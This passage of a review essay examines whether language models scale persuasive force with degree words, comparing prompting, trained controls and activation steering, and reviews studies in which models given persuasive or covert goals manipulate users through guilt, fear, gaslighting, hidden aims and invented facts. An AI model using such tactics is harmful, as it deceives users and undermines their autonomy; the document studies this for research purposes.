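If advocacy works like the schedule, readers should give nearly the same force ratings to arguments written "mildly", "somewhat forcefully" and "moderately forcefully". An argument written with no degree word should also get about the same rating, so a proper test would include one. The instructions need careful wording because "argue moderately" can mean "with medium force" or "in a moderate tone". A model that followed the second reading would produce the same dip that "moderately" caused in the schedule.

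The view also predicts that a word's effect will depend on the topic. In the test by Labroo and colleagues, Llama's argument about online privacy was already strongly worded at level 0, which left less room to strengthen it. "Mildly" and "strongly" should therefore produce more similar arguments on privacy than on a subject the model treats blandly by default. Within a conversation, the starting point is the previous draft, so "Make it considerably stronger" should greatly change a mild first draft about banning cars but have very little effect on a fifth draft that already includes a call for readers to recruit their neighbours.

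If this view is right, readers' ratings of persuasive force would stay flat across the weak words and then rise sharply somewhere around "considerably". Near the model's ceiling, asking for a "considerably stronger" draft might return the same draft with an explanation, while asking for one "as strong as possible" returns a more extreme draft. That would be awkward for a company, because the only request that still made the draft stronger would be the one that set no limit.

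If ratings of persuasive force rose steadily as the degree words in the instructions got stronger, with similar steps on every topic and in every round of a conversation, that would be strong evidence against the view. None of the studies of persuasive writing described so far varied degree words in this way. A fair test would also ask people to write mild and moderate arguments, to see how much theirs differ in force.

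### Numbers instead of words

One reply is that this evidence shows a problem with adverbs rather than with models. Vague words are imprecise between people too, so a user who cares about degree should give a number.

Each number on a scale needs a definition, however, and Labroo and colleagues defined only the two ends. *SAC* (2025), a method for setting personality traits in language models, scores each trait from 1 (weak) to 5 (highly pronounced) by averaging five separate ratings, including how often the trait appears and how deep it goes. A similar rubric for persuasion might specify that a level 2 argument concedes the main counterargument and a level 4 argument ends with a call to act.

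Without such a rubric, numeric settings seem to fall short in the same way as requests for emotion. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 real writing requests to Qwen3 8B, with settings such as "formality: 2/7". GPT-5-mini then rated each quality in the results from 1 to 7. On average, raising a setting by one level raised the rating by 0.32, so going from 1 to 7 raised it by about two points out of a possible six.

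They compared this with a method much like the one in *DIAL*, applied to a single phrase such as "in a formal tone". The slope rose to 0.61, or nearly four points over the full scale. A strength of 1 is the phrase's normal effect, and going beyond about 3.3 added little, so the finished tool's slider stops at 3.

Both slopes depend on an LLM judge that agreed only moderately with human raters (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The requests also combined several qualities, and models lose some control when they have to set two at once, so the slope for a single quality might well be higher.

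Zhang, Liu and colleagues asked 12 participants to reproduce target texts, once by chatting with the model and once with on-screen controls, including a slider. On average, the results met 3.61 of four stated preferences with the controls and 3.31 with chat alone. People therefore got closer to the text they wanted with the controls, but raters marked each preference only as met or missed, so the scores don't show whether the slider changed the text in even steps.

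### Training on scored examples

A model can also learn what the numbers mean. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, an early method from the chip company NVIDIA, did this in four steps:

1. They took responses that people had already rated for seven qualities, including humour, toxicity and helpfulness, converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9, and trained a model to predict them.
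2. They used that model to score a much larger collection of conversations.
3. They trained a new language model on the requests, scores and responses together, so that it learned which kind of response goes with which scores.
4. They had the new model write responses with quality set to 9, scored the results, and trained it again on those.

SteerLM lets a user ask for humour at 9 and toxicity at 0, but its main evaluation fixed quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0, and compared the answers with ChatGPT 3.5's. SteerLM did slightly better, but this doesn't show whether humour at 5 is half as funny as humour at 9. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the original method doesn't explicitly make responses match the requested scores. A later version, SteerLM 2.0, generates several responses to the same request and trains the model towards those that fit the scores better.

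Kim and Khalid explain their weak slopes by noting that this sort of training can only teach degrees that appear in the examples. Their method generated several replies to each request and taught the model to prefer replies closer to the target. But the most extreme reply in each batch had an average valence of only 0.22 in either direction and an average arousal of 0.13. No batch contained a truly excited reply, so the model couldn't learn to prefer one. Replacing the written tag that gave the model its target with a learned code didn't help.

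When they requested extreme targets more often and generated more replies with more randomness, the valence slope rose from 0.26 to 0.40, and to 0.44 in Qwen3 8B. A reply to news about autism research went from "a very encouraging development" to "I'm thrilled to hear about the latest breakthrough". Arousal in Llama hardly improved, averaging 0.14 and varying widely between training runs. The same problem could easily affect persuasion. A model trained on polite, balanced arguments probably won't argue fiercely, even at the highest setting.

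### Adding a direction to the model's internal state

Activation steering skips the instruction altogether. While a language model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers, its activations, that represent the text so far. Researchers can change that list directly:

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

Here *h* is the model's original state, *v* is a direction associated with some quality, and *a* is the strength. A simple way to find *v* is to take the model's average state over texts that have the quality and subtract its average state over texts that lack it. For persuasion, the texts would be forceful and flat arguments, and *v* would also include anything else that separates the two groups, such as length or invented deadlines.

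In principle, *a* provides the smooth control that adverbs don't, since it can take any value. But if *a* is too large, the topic gets lost. Suppose the state has just two numbers, force and topic, and starts at (3, 4), with *v* = (1, 0). At *a* = 2 the state becomes (5, 4), which is more forceful but still recognisably about the topic. At *a* = 20 it becomes (23, 4), and force overwhelms the topic. Real states have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. As *a* grows, the state points more and more along *v*, whatever the user asked about.

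Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods in *AxBench*, a benchmark from Stanford University, and found that with every method, stronger steering made responses less relevant to the user's request. When they steered the models' earlier layers, increasing the strength made the wanted concept more prominent at first and then less so.

Other tests show that steering can badly damage a model's output. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the average relevance score was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompting, and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. Steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits and misaligned behaviour, but did much worse when the model had to imitate public figures. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, the strength of steering also greatly affected how easy human readers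 found the text to understand.

Developers can limit the range of settings to keep the text readable, but this also shortens the scale. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) caps each slider before perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, rises by half or scores on standard tests fall by a quarter. Each slider starts at the weakest setting with a detectable effect.

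A given value of *a* doesn't produce a fixed amount of a trait either. Jin and colleagues used a trained steering method, which is more elaborate than adding a single direction. In one version of their Qwen model, reaching an average score of 60 out of 100 took a strength of 0.61 for making things up, 0.87 for sycophancy and 1.22 for evil. They had to measure these strengths again whenever they retrained the steering component. They also compared the scores each method could reach before average coherence fell below 75 out of 100. For evil in Qwen, adding a single direction reached 3.3 and the trained method reached 71.5, while for sycophancy both got close to 90. The range available for one trait was therefore no guide to the range for the other, and the range for persuasive force presumably can't be predicted from other traits either.

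### Prompting compared with steering

Plain instructions have often outperformed steering overall. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models and had an LLM judge score every response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. They combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.543 for the best steering method, which learned its direction from examples, and 0.239 for the simple difference between averages. Prompting's lead was much wider on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one, because prompting improved greatly with size.

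Directions from sparse autoencoders did worse still, at 0.165. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break a model's internal state into thousands of features, in the hope that each corresponds to a recognisable idea. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the test was unfair to the method. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, it came close to LoRA, a form of additional training that takes little compute. That is a big improvement, but LoRA itself averaged only 0.615 in the original comparison, well behind prompting.

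However, *AxBench* measures whether a concept is present, not how strongly it is expressed. It tried 14 steering strengths for each concept and kept only the best one, so the final score leaves out the intermediate settings that a persuasion slider needs. A method could score far below another on this benchmark and still be better at expressing a concept to a requested degree.

Tests that do set a target suggest the opposite. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) compared phrases such as "a little bit angry" with edits to a model's internals. In *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked two small models for text with exact scores from 0 to 4 on five qualities at once. They used helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity for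 ordinary conversation, and a similar set for computer code.

Their method replaces the fixed push of *a·v* with a correction that depends on the remaining distance. A small network looks at the unfinished response and predicts its final scores, *V(h)*. If the prediction differs from the target *τ*, the software adjusts the state to shrink the squared error:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \nabla_h \left(V(h) - \tau\right)^2$$

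The correction shrinks as the prediction approaches the target, so in principle it stops at the target. The table shows how often each approach hit all five scores exactly, counting only requests where the model's ordinary response had missed. "Higher" and "lower" are two sets of target scores.

| Task and target | Model | Scores in the prompt | Fixed direction | Correction towards target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
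| Conversation, higher | Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4% | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Conversation, higher | Phi-4-mini | 5.2% | 2.6% | 8.3% |
| Conversation, lower | Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| Conversation, lower | Phi-4-mini | 5.2% | 4.0% | 9.1% |
| Code, higher | Llama 3.2 3B | 6.8% | 12.7% | 17.5% |
| Code, higher | Phi-4-mini | 9.5% | 16.5% | 26.2% |
| Code, lower | Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1% | 6.8% | 30.7% |
| Code, lower | Phi-4-mini | 2.2% | 4.5% | 22.3% |

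The correction did best every time, but the rates look worse than they are because getting all five qualities exactly right is hard. A model with a 60% chance of getting each quality right, independently of the others, would get all five right only about 8% of the time. The correction's gains were also uneven. In conversation with the higher target, Llama's responses were on average a total of 2.16 points from the target with the correction, 2.17 with the scores in the prompt, and 2.19 with no control. For code with the lower target, the average was 1.95 with the correction and 2.85 with prompting.

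The reply that strength can be set directly has some merit, at least for style, traits and simple quality scores in small models. But it is of limited use to most people who want a measured argument, because steering requires access to a model's internal state, and scaling the effect of a phrase requires the model's word probabilities. A charity that uses a commercial model through a chat window usually has neither, so it must still ask for the strength it wants in words or numbers.

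## The view that asking for more persuasion also brings manipulation

According to this view, a model asked to argue at five levels of strength could get their order exactly right and still add manipulation that nobody asked for. Models learn to write from human text, and people often persuade with guilt, fear and false deadlines, so a user who asks for a stronger argument may get some of these tactics too.

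Researchers can test this view by telling a model to reply normally, to persuade, or to manipulate, and comparing the results. If the view is correct, the model will manipulate more when told only to persuade than when told to reply normally.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

Models use persuasive techniques even when not told to persuade. For *Spontaneous Persuasion*, researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Washington took 40 questions from four Reddit forums, on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations of how things work. Five models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3) discussed each question with simulated users in 15 styles, such as arguing back or asking for advice. The researchers ran each combination with two versions of the assistant's instruction, producing 6,000 conversations.

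The plain version only told the model to write the assistant's next reply, but 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one of 40 listed persuasive techniques. Logical appeals were the most common, at 68.9% of replies, followed by framing (presenting something in a particular light), at 34.3%. Of 372 popular human comments on the same questions, 63.4% contained a technique. People appealed to negative emotions more often than the models did, and only people made threats. The models rarely or never used time pressure.

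The method partly explains the near-perfect total. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies and was told to find up to three techniques in each. Its precision was only 58.3%, so many of the techniques it named had not been marked by the human annotators. The list of techniques is also so broad that a step-by-step explanation of why nicotine patches work counts as a logical appeal.

Persuasive techniques are not necessarily manipulative. Citing a true statistic about smoking is rational persuasion, and encouraging someone with depression may simply be kind. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of replies overall. The audit therefore provides a baseline for persuasion but not for manipulation.

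### What a request to persuade adds

The other version of the instruction cast the model as an expert in simplifying complex information and asked it to convince the user that its answer was correct. It didn't tell the model which answer to defend. Logical appeals rose by 8.4 percentage points and framing by 18.4. Prompts to reflect, such as asking a smoker why they want to quit now, fell by 17.6 points to 3.7% of replies.

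An honest advocate would do most of this. Using more logic is no cause for concern, and framing can be fair or unfair. "Nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients dies" can both be true, but they leave different impressions.

The drop in reflection is closer to what worries supporters of this view. Rational persuasion leaves people room to think an argument over, and a model that stops asking users what they think leaves them less room. But leaving out a question is much less manipulative than inventing a deadline. The change of role could also explain part of the drop, since an expert explaining a topic would probably ask fewer questions anyway. On this evidence, asking a model to persuade makes it more one-sided and assertive, which is less than the view claims.

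### Helpful, persuasive and manipulative chatbots

Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of instruction in *ChatbotManip* and had people judge the results. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024. Each prompt described a situation, listed the possible outcomes, and named the one the chatbot should steer the user towards. In one case, an airport assistant had to steer a family towards buying a fast pass through security. Other cases involved career decisions, past referendums and controversial opinions.

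The prompt then either named one of seven manipulative tactics or told the chatbot to be persuasive or to be helpful. The tactics were guilt-tripping, peer pressure, gaslighting, emotional blackmail, fear enhancement, reciprocity pressure (doing a small favour to create a sense of debt) and negging (making people feel bad about themselves so they comply). The same model wrote both the chatbot's lines and the user's.

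Supporters of this view can most easily point to ratings of 553 chatbot conversations. Seven annotators, who had all passed a test on the definitions, rated how far they agreed that the chatbot was being manipulative. They saw manipulation in 10% of conversations where the prompt asked the chatbot to be helpful, 75% where it asked for persuasion and 84% where it asked for a manipulative tactic. Most of the increase therefore appeared when the prompt asked only for persuasion.

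In one published example from the persuasive condition, a navigation assistant offered a driver a paid routing service, and the driver asked for a free alternative route instead. The assistant kept returning to the paid service, promised fuel savings of up to $50 a month, and warned, "With our free routes, you'll still be stuck in traffic." The driver eventually subscribed. Readers will disagree about whether this is manipulation or an ordinary hard sell, and the savings claim can't be checked because the product is fictional.

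That difficulty affects the 75% figure too. Contro and colleagues define gaslighting as making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice. A good counterargument also makes people doubt their judgement, and a persuasive chatbot is meant to supply counterarguments. Annotators found gaslighting in 56% of the persuasive conversations, fear enhancement in 27% and guilt-tripping in 26%. The definition of fear enhancement doesn't require the danger to be exaggerated, so an honest warning could qualify.

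The annotators also agreed much more on whether the chatbot was manipulative at all than on whether it used particular tactics, so the overall ratings are more trustworthy than the breakdown by tactic. Three people each read the same 100 conversations, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 for manipulation in general, 0.38 for gaslighting and 0.23 for guilt-tripping. Gwet's AC1, a measure that works better when one answer is far more common than the others, was 0.80, 0.24 and 0.36 respectively.

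The wording of the prompt may also have encouraged manipulation. The published template introduces the tactic with the phrase "Use this type of manipulation", and the paper treats "persuasive" and "helpful" as alternatives for the same slot. If the researchers kept that phrase in every prompt, it gave the persuasive chatbots a strong hint to manipulate. The phrase can't have been enough on its own, because the helpful conversations rarely looked manipulative, but the word "helpful" may have counteracted it while "persuasive" did not.

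### Gemini 3 Pro with real participants

Akbulut and colleagues studied a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, in conversation with real people. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 on questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition. Some then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges, while others read short arguments on cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side.

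The model had a covert goal in every conversation and received one of two instructions. The "cues" instruction was to use the eight manipulative cues. The "goal-only" instruction didn't mention the cues and prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant. The goal-only condition is closer to a plain request to persuade, although most people who ask for a persuasive text don't ask the model to hide its purpose.

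Besides guilt, fear, social conformity pressure and false urgency, the cues are:

- false promises
- othering and maligning, which means attributing bad qualities to an outside group or unfairly blaming it
- doubt in one's environment, such as casting suspicion on the news media or the people around the participant
- doubt in one's own perception, which includes gaslighting

In the policy conversations, an LLM judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under the cues instruction and in 8.8% under the goal-only instruction. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering were the most common cues. The researchers reported no cue rates for finance or health because they had validated the judge only on policy.

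No participant talked to a model that was only trying to help, so these two rates don't measure how much the covert goal added. The researchers tested this with simulated users. The cue rate was 1.9% when the model was told to help the user reach a decision, 22.3% when it had a covert goal, and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. The covert goal, which gave the model a side to argue for, raised the rate nearly twelvefold.

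The simulated conversations are a partial answer to the objection that a strict rater will find manipulation in any text that pushes harder. Under the definition Akbulut and colleagues use, a forceful but accurate warning should not count as an appeal to fear. However, the judge may not have been able to tell the two apart. Its accuracy was 94.8% on clear examples but only 57.3% on a set of harder ones. In a small additional check on difficult cases, experts agreed only slightly with the judge (an alpha of 0.15) and no better than chance with laypeople (−0.046). With a different judge, the 8.8% rate could easily have been 5% or 15%, though the order of the conditions would be less likely to reverse.

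The rates for simulated users are much higher than those for real participants. The researchers think this is probably because simulated people behave differently in conversation. They also note that they could prompt the model to act more adversarially because there were no real people to protect.

A cue rate can also understate manipulation, because it can miss false claims that a request for persuasion leads a model to make. A false statistic is deceptive, but it counts only if it also does something on the list of cues, such as exaggerating a danger or promising an unlikely reward.

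### Effects on beliefs and actions

If models manipulate because manipulation persuades, they should have persuaded people more under the cues instruction than under the goal-only instruction. They did in some comparisons, but not in most.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if the participant's score moved at least halfway from its starting point to the nearer end of the scale, and as flipped if the score crossed the midpoint to the model's side. They also asked participants to commit to an action, such as signing a petition or speaking to an adviser, and to give up or risk part of their bonus payment.

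The table shows odds ratios, which compare each condition with reading the cards. A value of 1 means no difference. In the finance studies, 316 participants strengthened their belief under the cues instruction and 328 did not. Among the card readers, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is (316/328) ÷ (99/489), or 4.76.

| Outcome | Policy, cues | Policy, goal only | Finance, cues | Finance, goal only | Health, cues | Health, goal only |
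|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 | 1.39 | 4.76 | 3.53 | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 | 1.83 | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| Agreed to act | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

Talking to the model had a large effect on beliefs about investments and a moderate one on beliefs about policy. The effects on actions were smaller, and several could be due to chance, including those on donations in the policy studies and on requests for financial advice.

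The cues instruction did reliably better than the goal-only instruction in three of the 12 comparisons: strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health. In policy, the only domain where cue rates were measured, more than three times as many responses contained cues under the cues instruction, but the two conditions did not differ reliably on any outcome.

Health was also unusual because, under the goal-only instruction, participants were less likely to strengthen their belief than if they had read the cards. The health cards may partly explain this, since they looked like focus-group reviews and worked better than the cards in the other domains. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, which the researchers suspect may reflect the model's built-in caution about medical topics.

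Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in participants' beliefs and behaviour, while othering and doubt in one's environment correlated with more change in beliefs. These correlations are exploratory. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, and they revised the results after finding a data-filtering error. Causation could also run the other way, because a model may be more likely to appeal to guilt when a participant resists persuasion.

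*To Manipulate or Not* (2026) reported a similar result when models argued with other models. Adding an instruction to manipulate did not make the persuading model consistently more successful. The instruction made manipulation a goal but did not specify tactics.

Models may still manipulate when asked to persuade, and manipulation is objectionable even when it fails. But this evidence counts against the explanation that models manipulate because it is the most effective way to carry out such a request. It is at least as plausible that they are imitating human persuaders. If so, a company could remove the cues from its product without making it much less persuasive, at least on policy questions.

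Participants seem to have noticed little of the difference. After the policy conversations, they rated how balanced and objective the chatbot's perspective had been on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.70 in the goal-only condition and 3.50 in the cues condition, although the model argued for one side in both. Muir and colleagues' participants readily recognised manipulative techniques in written descriptions. Recognising them during a conversation is probably harder, so a user who asks for a forceful text may not notice manipulative techniques in it, even after reading it through.

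### Why 75% and 8.8% are not rival estimates

The studies can't show that manipulation under a request to persuade has fallen from 75% to 8.8%, though the two headline figures alone might suggest it. The table sets their results side by side.

| Model's instruction | Contro and colleagues: conversations seen as manipulative | Akbulut and colleagues, simulated users: responses with a cue | Akbulut and colleagues, real participants: responses with a cue |
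|---|---|---|---|
| Help the user | 10% | 1.9% | not tested |
| Persuade, or pursue a covert goal | 75% | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Use manipulative tactics | 84% | 64.5% | 30.3% |

The models are more than a year apart. Unlike the 2024 models, Gemini 3 Pro was instructed not to deceive. People judged the older conversations as a whole, whereas an LLM judge checked Gemini's responses for eight specific cues.

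The unit of counting matters most for the arithmetic. A conversation gives a model several chances to manipulate, and one bad response can be enough to make the whole exchange manipulative. Suppose a conversation has five responses, each with an 8.8% chance of containing a cue, independently of the others. The chance of at least one cue is then:

$$1 - (1 - 0.088)^5 \approx 0.37$$

If 8.8% of responses contain a cue and cues occur independently, 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower because cues are likely to cluster. A model that has used guilt once with a person may well use it again. If every affected conversation had a cue in all five responses, the share would be only 8.8%. Longer conversations would be more likely to contain a cue.

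The same calculation for simulated users gives 9% of conversations when the model is helping, 72% when it has a covert goal, and 99% when it is told to manipulate. The first two figures are close to the 10% and 75% that Contro and colleagues found, also with simulated users. The studies differ in so many ways that the match could easily be a coincidence, but it does mean that the results give no good reason to think newer models manipulate less.

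### A wider range of newer models

Gemini 3 Pro is only one model, and it may be unusually compliant. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that it accepted almost any request to persuade, while recent GPT and Claude models nearly always refused the extreme ones.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model advised a simulated user in 1,000 situations, such as choosing a savings product or planning a career. GPT-4o played the user and also judged the conversations, scoring each of 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. The four models that averaged more than 30 were DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it ranked second among the 13 on a public leaderboard of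 general ability, so more capable models aren't always more manipulative.

These totals don't show what a plain request to persuade produces. The standard prompt gave the model a hidden goal, described the user's psychological weaknesses, and told the model never to mention the goal. The judge then read the model's private reasoning as well as its replies, and counted hiding a goal behind apparent neutrality as manipulation. A model could therefore score points for manipulation just by following the prompt. The researchers also told the judge not to give zeros lightly, and to treat even one unnecessary sentence of empathy as a possible sign of manipulation. After they adjusted for individual scoring habits, the judge's totals correlated moderately with human scores (0.459).

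Comparisons that use the same judge are more useful. In 4,000 further conversations, Yue and colleagues changed the goals of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. One set of prompts added pressure to achieve a result, such as steering the user to a particular option, prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. Of these studies, this came closest to asking a model that was already persuading to persuade more.

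Under the added pressure, DeepSeek-V3.2 used more emotional appeals. Its score for encouraging dependency rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36, and the simulated users' resistance fell. But its score for inventing facts fell by 0.47 and its score for claiming false authority by 0.23, so the pressure changed the kind of manipulation as much as the amount. For GPT-5.4, the users' resistance and the scores for the most serious strategies hardly changed.

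The GPT-5.4 result is evidence against the claim that pressure to persuade always brings more manipulation. A model can evidently be pressed to pursue a goal without resorting to emotional blackmail, which Yue and colleagues suggest may be due to better safety training. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) likewise found no stable tendency to manipulate in frontier models. When a model could misrepresent its future actions, manipulation depended mainly on how much the task rewarded it and how much the user tolerated it. The difficulty of manipulating mattered more when the model had to distort facts. The link between persuasion and manipulation therefore seems to vary with the model and the task.

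### The reply that a prohibition works

A sceptic can accept all these results and still think the problem is easy to solve. If a request to persuade leaves the choice of tactics open, the user can add "do not manipulate". On this view, it is encouraging that only 8.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses contained a manipulative cue when the model had a covert goal and was told not to deceive.

The study can't confirm that the order was responsible, because no group of participants talked to a model with the same goal but no prohibition. The order also didn't cover everything the judge was looking for. It ruled out misinformation and deception, but a model can make someone feel guilty without saying anything false. Some of the 8.8% may therefore come from a model that fully obeyed its instructions.

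Appeals to fear differ because, by definition, they involve an exaggerated or invented danger. They were among the most common cues in both conditions, so if the judge labelled them correctly, the model sometimes broke the prohibition.

Yue and colleagues provide more direct evidence that instructions can reduce manipulation. Their other set of prompts told the models to prioritize objective, complete information and the user's autonomy, and to avoid hidden guidance or emotional intervention. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores fell by 1.41 for encouraging dependency and by 1.03 for emotional blackmail. It also invented fewer facts and claimed false authority less often. But its scores rose for vagueness and for hiding its aims, although the researchers think this may be cautious wording and not clearly harmful.

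But a model with those instructions has largely stopped trying to persuade. The result shows that a developer can reduce manipulation and persuasion together, whereas the sceptic needs a model that argues as hard as it can without using guilt or false deadlines. Human writers can do this, as the exhaust-fumes version of the car-ban argument illustrates, so the task itself doesn't make it impossible.

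The studies compared different kinds of request, but none counted the manipulative cues from one model at mild, moderate and maximal levels of requested persuasion. Manipulation might rise steadily with the requested strength, or it might appear only when the model is told to argue "as strongly as possible". If it appears only then, a company could avoid most of it by keeping its product below the top setting.

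In a better experiment, researchers would request an argument at several strengths, each with and without a rule naming forbidden tactics, and have people check every text for both force and manipulation cues. They could also offer the model a choice of tactics, as in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), where a model instructed to manipulate saw three tactics at each turn and could use one or none. If models used the offered tactics more often as the requested strength rose, that would be good evidence for the view. If the rule kept the cue rate near zero while readers still found the maximal texts much more forceful than the mild ones, the sceptic would be right.

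## Whether ranking texts in order is enough to show calibration

Labroo and colleagues measured only how well the texts were ordered by persuasive force. Gemma's near-perfect score of 0.98 is possible even if a reader could barely tell the five levels apart. To test spacing and range, researchers also need to measure how far apart the texts are, using a judge whose sense of distance resembles a human reader's.

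### Scores, rankings and pairs

A judge can score each text alone, rank a whole list, or compare texts two at a time. When the judge is a language model, the layout of the prompt can affect the results of all three methods.

Even when a judge scores one text at a time, the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can bias its choice. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models rate stories, summaries and chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and varied the order of the five options. An unbiased judge would choose each place in the list 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, favored the first place (27.8%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference. Depending on the judge and the data, reordering the options changed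 which answer scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts.

LLM judges may have particular trouble with the middle of the scale. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), an LLM judge rating fluency on a five-point scale agreed with the human consensus 73% of the time, and most of the disagreements were about middling scores. If judges of persuasion behave the same way, their scores are least reliable for texts meant to argue "moderately", and those scores matter most in a test of graded instructions.

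Labroo and colleagues first had models rank a whole list of texts, but gave up this method. They showed five texts in random order, so an unbiased judge would rank the first text shown lowest 20% of the time. For humour, Llama 70B ranked it lowest 38.7% of the time and Qwen 72B 66.7%. For persuasiveness, the figures were 16.0% and 37.3%, so Llama's bias had disappeared but Qwen's was still large.

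Comparing pairs is simpler, but the order in which the two texts are shown still affects the result. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four LLM judges to pick the better of two summaries of a news article and showed every pair in both orders. In 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout, the judge chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary each time. It usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. Letting the judges answer "equal" and having them reflect first reduced the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%.

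Judges also differ greatly in how much the order of the texts affects their verdicts. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model favoured the second text in 794 of them and the first text in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons and a much weaker preference.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't find a clear difference in quality. The summaries in their study were very similar, as are texts written at neighbouring levels of persuasion. Position bias is therefore likely to be worst when judges compare "mildly" with "moderately", and hardly noticeable when they compare "mildly" with "as strongly as possible".

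### Turning choices into distances

Comparisons can still provide distances if there are enough of them. The usual method is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Suppose each text has a strength *s*, and the chance that a judge picks text *i* over text *j* as the more forceful is its share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

An Elo rating puts strength on a logarithmic scale, *R* = 400 log₁₀ *s*. Substituting this into the first formula gives:

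$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

If the gap is 100 points, the judge picks the stronger text with probability 1/(1 + 10^−0.25), or 64% of the time. Conversely, if the judge picks one text with probability *p*, the gap is 400 log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a text that wins nine comparisons out of ten is 382 points ahead.

Gaps between scores add up, which lets researchers predict comparisons they haven't made. If text A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, each gap is 100 points, so A should be 200 points ahead of C and beat it 76% of the time. If A and C instead beat each other equally often, a single scale doesn't fit these texts. That could easily happen with persuasion, because one text may be more emotional and another more certain.

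Adding 500 points to every Elo rating changes no prediction, so the ratings can't show whether a level 0 text is free of persuasion or just less persuasive than the others. To tell the difference, researchers need at least one reference text that people agree is neutral.

The other limit is that a gap measures how reliably the judge can tell two texts apart, which is not quite the same as how different they are. A judge that always noticed one extra exclamation mark would put a huge gap between two almost identical arguments. The totals that Labroo and colleagues used have a similar problem. If a judge puts five texts in the right order every time, the texts win 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 comparisons. These totals are evenly spaced even when the differences between the texts are not equal.

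Position bias also distorts distances, even when researchers show every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge picks the first text in half of all comparisons, whatever the texts say, and picks the stronger text 90% of the time in the rest. Over both orders, the picks based on position split evenly, so the stronger text wins 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of the time. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 382 points to 147. If the judge picks by position mainly when texts are similar, small gaps shrink more than large ones and even steps look uneven.

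One remedy is to estimate the display-order bias together with the ratings. *DIAL*, a paper on LLM judges unrelated to the steering study of the same name, notes that the standard model of paired comparisons can include a term for display order. In Elo terms, the text shown first gets a bonus of *b* points, and the software finds the value of *b* that best fits the verdicts.

### Ten degrees of anger

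The fullest early test of calibration, *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024), used this kind of rating. It asked models to answer questions with anger, happiness, formality, understandability or conciseness set to one of ten levels, from 0 to 9. The 1,500 questions included "Why do you consistently interrupt me when I'm trying to have a serious conversation?" The models were Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now long outdated.

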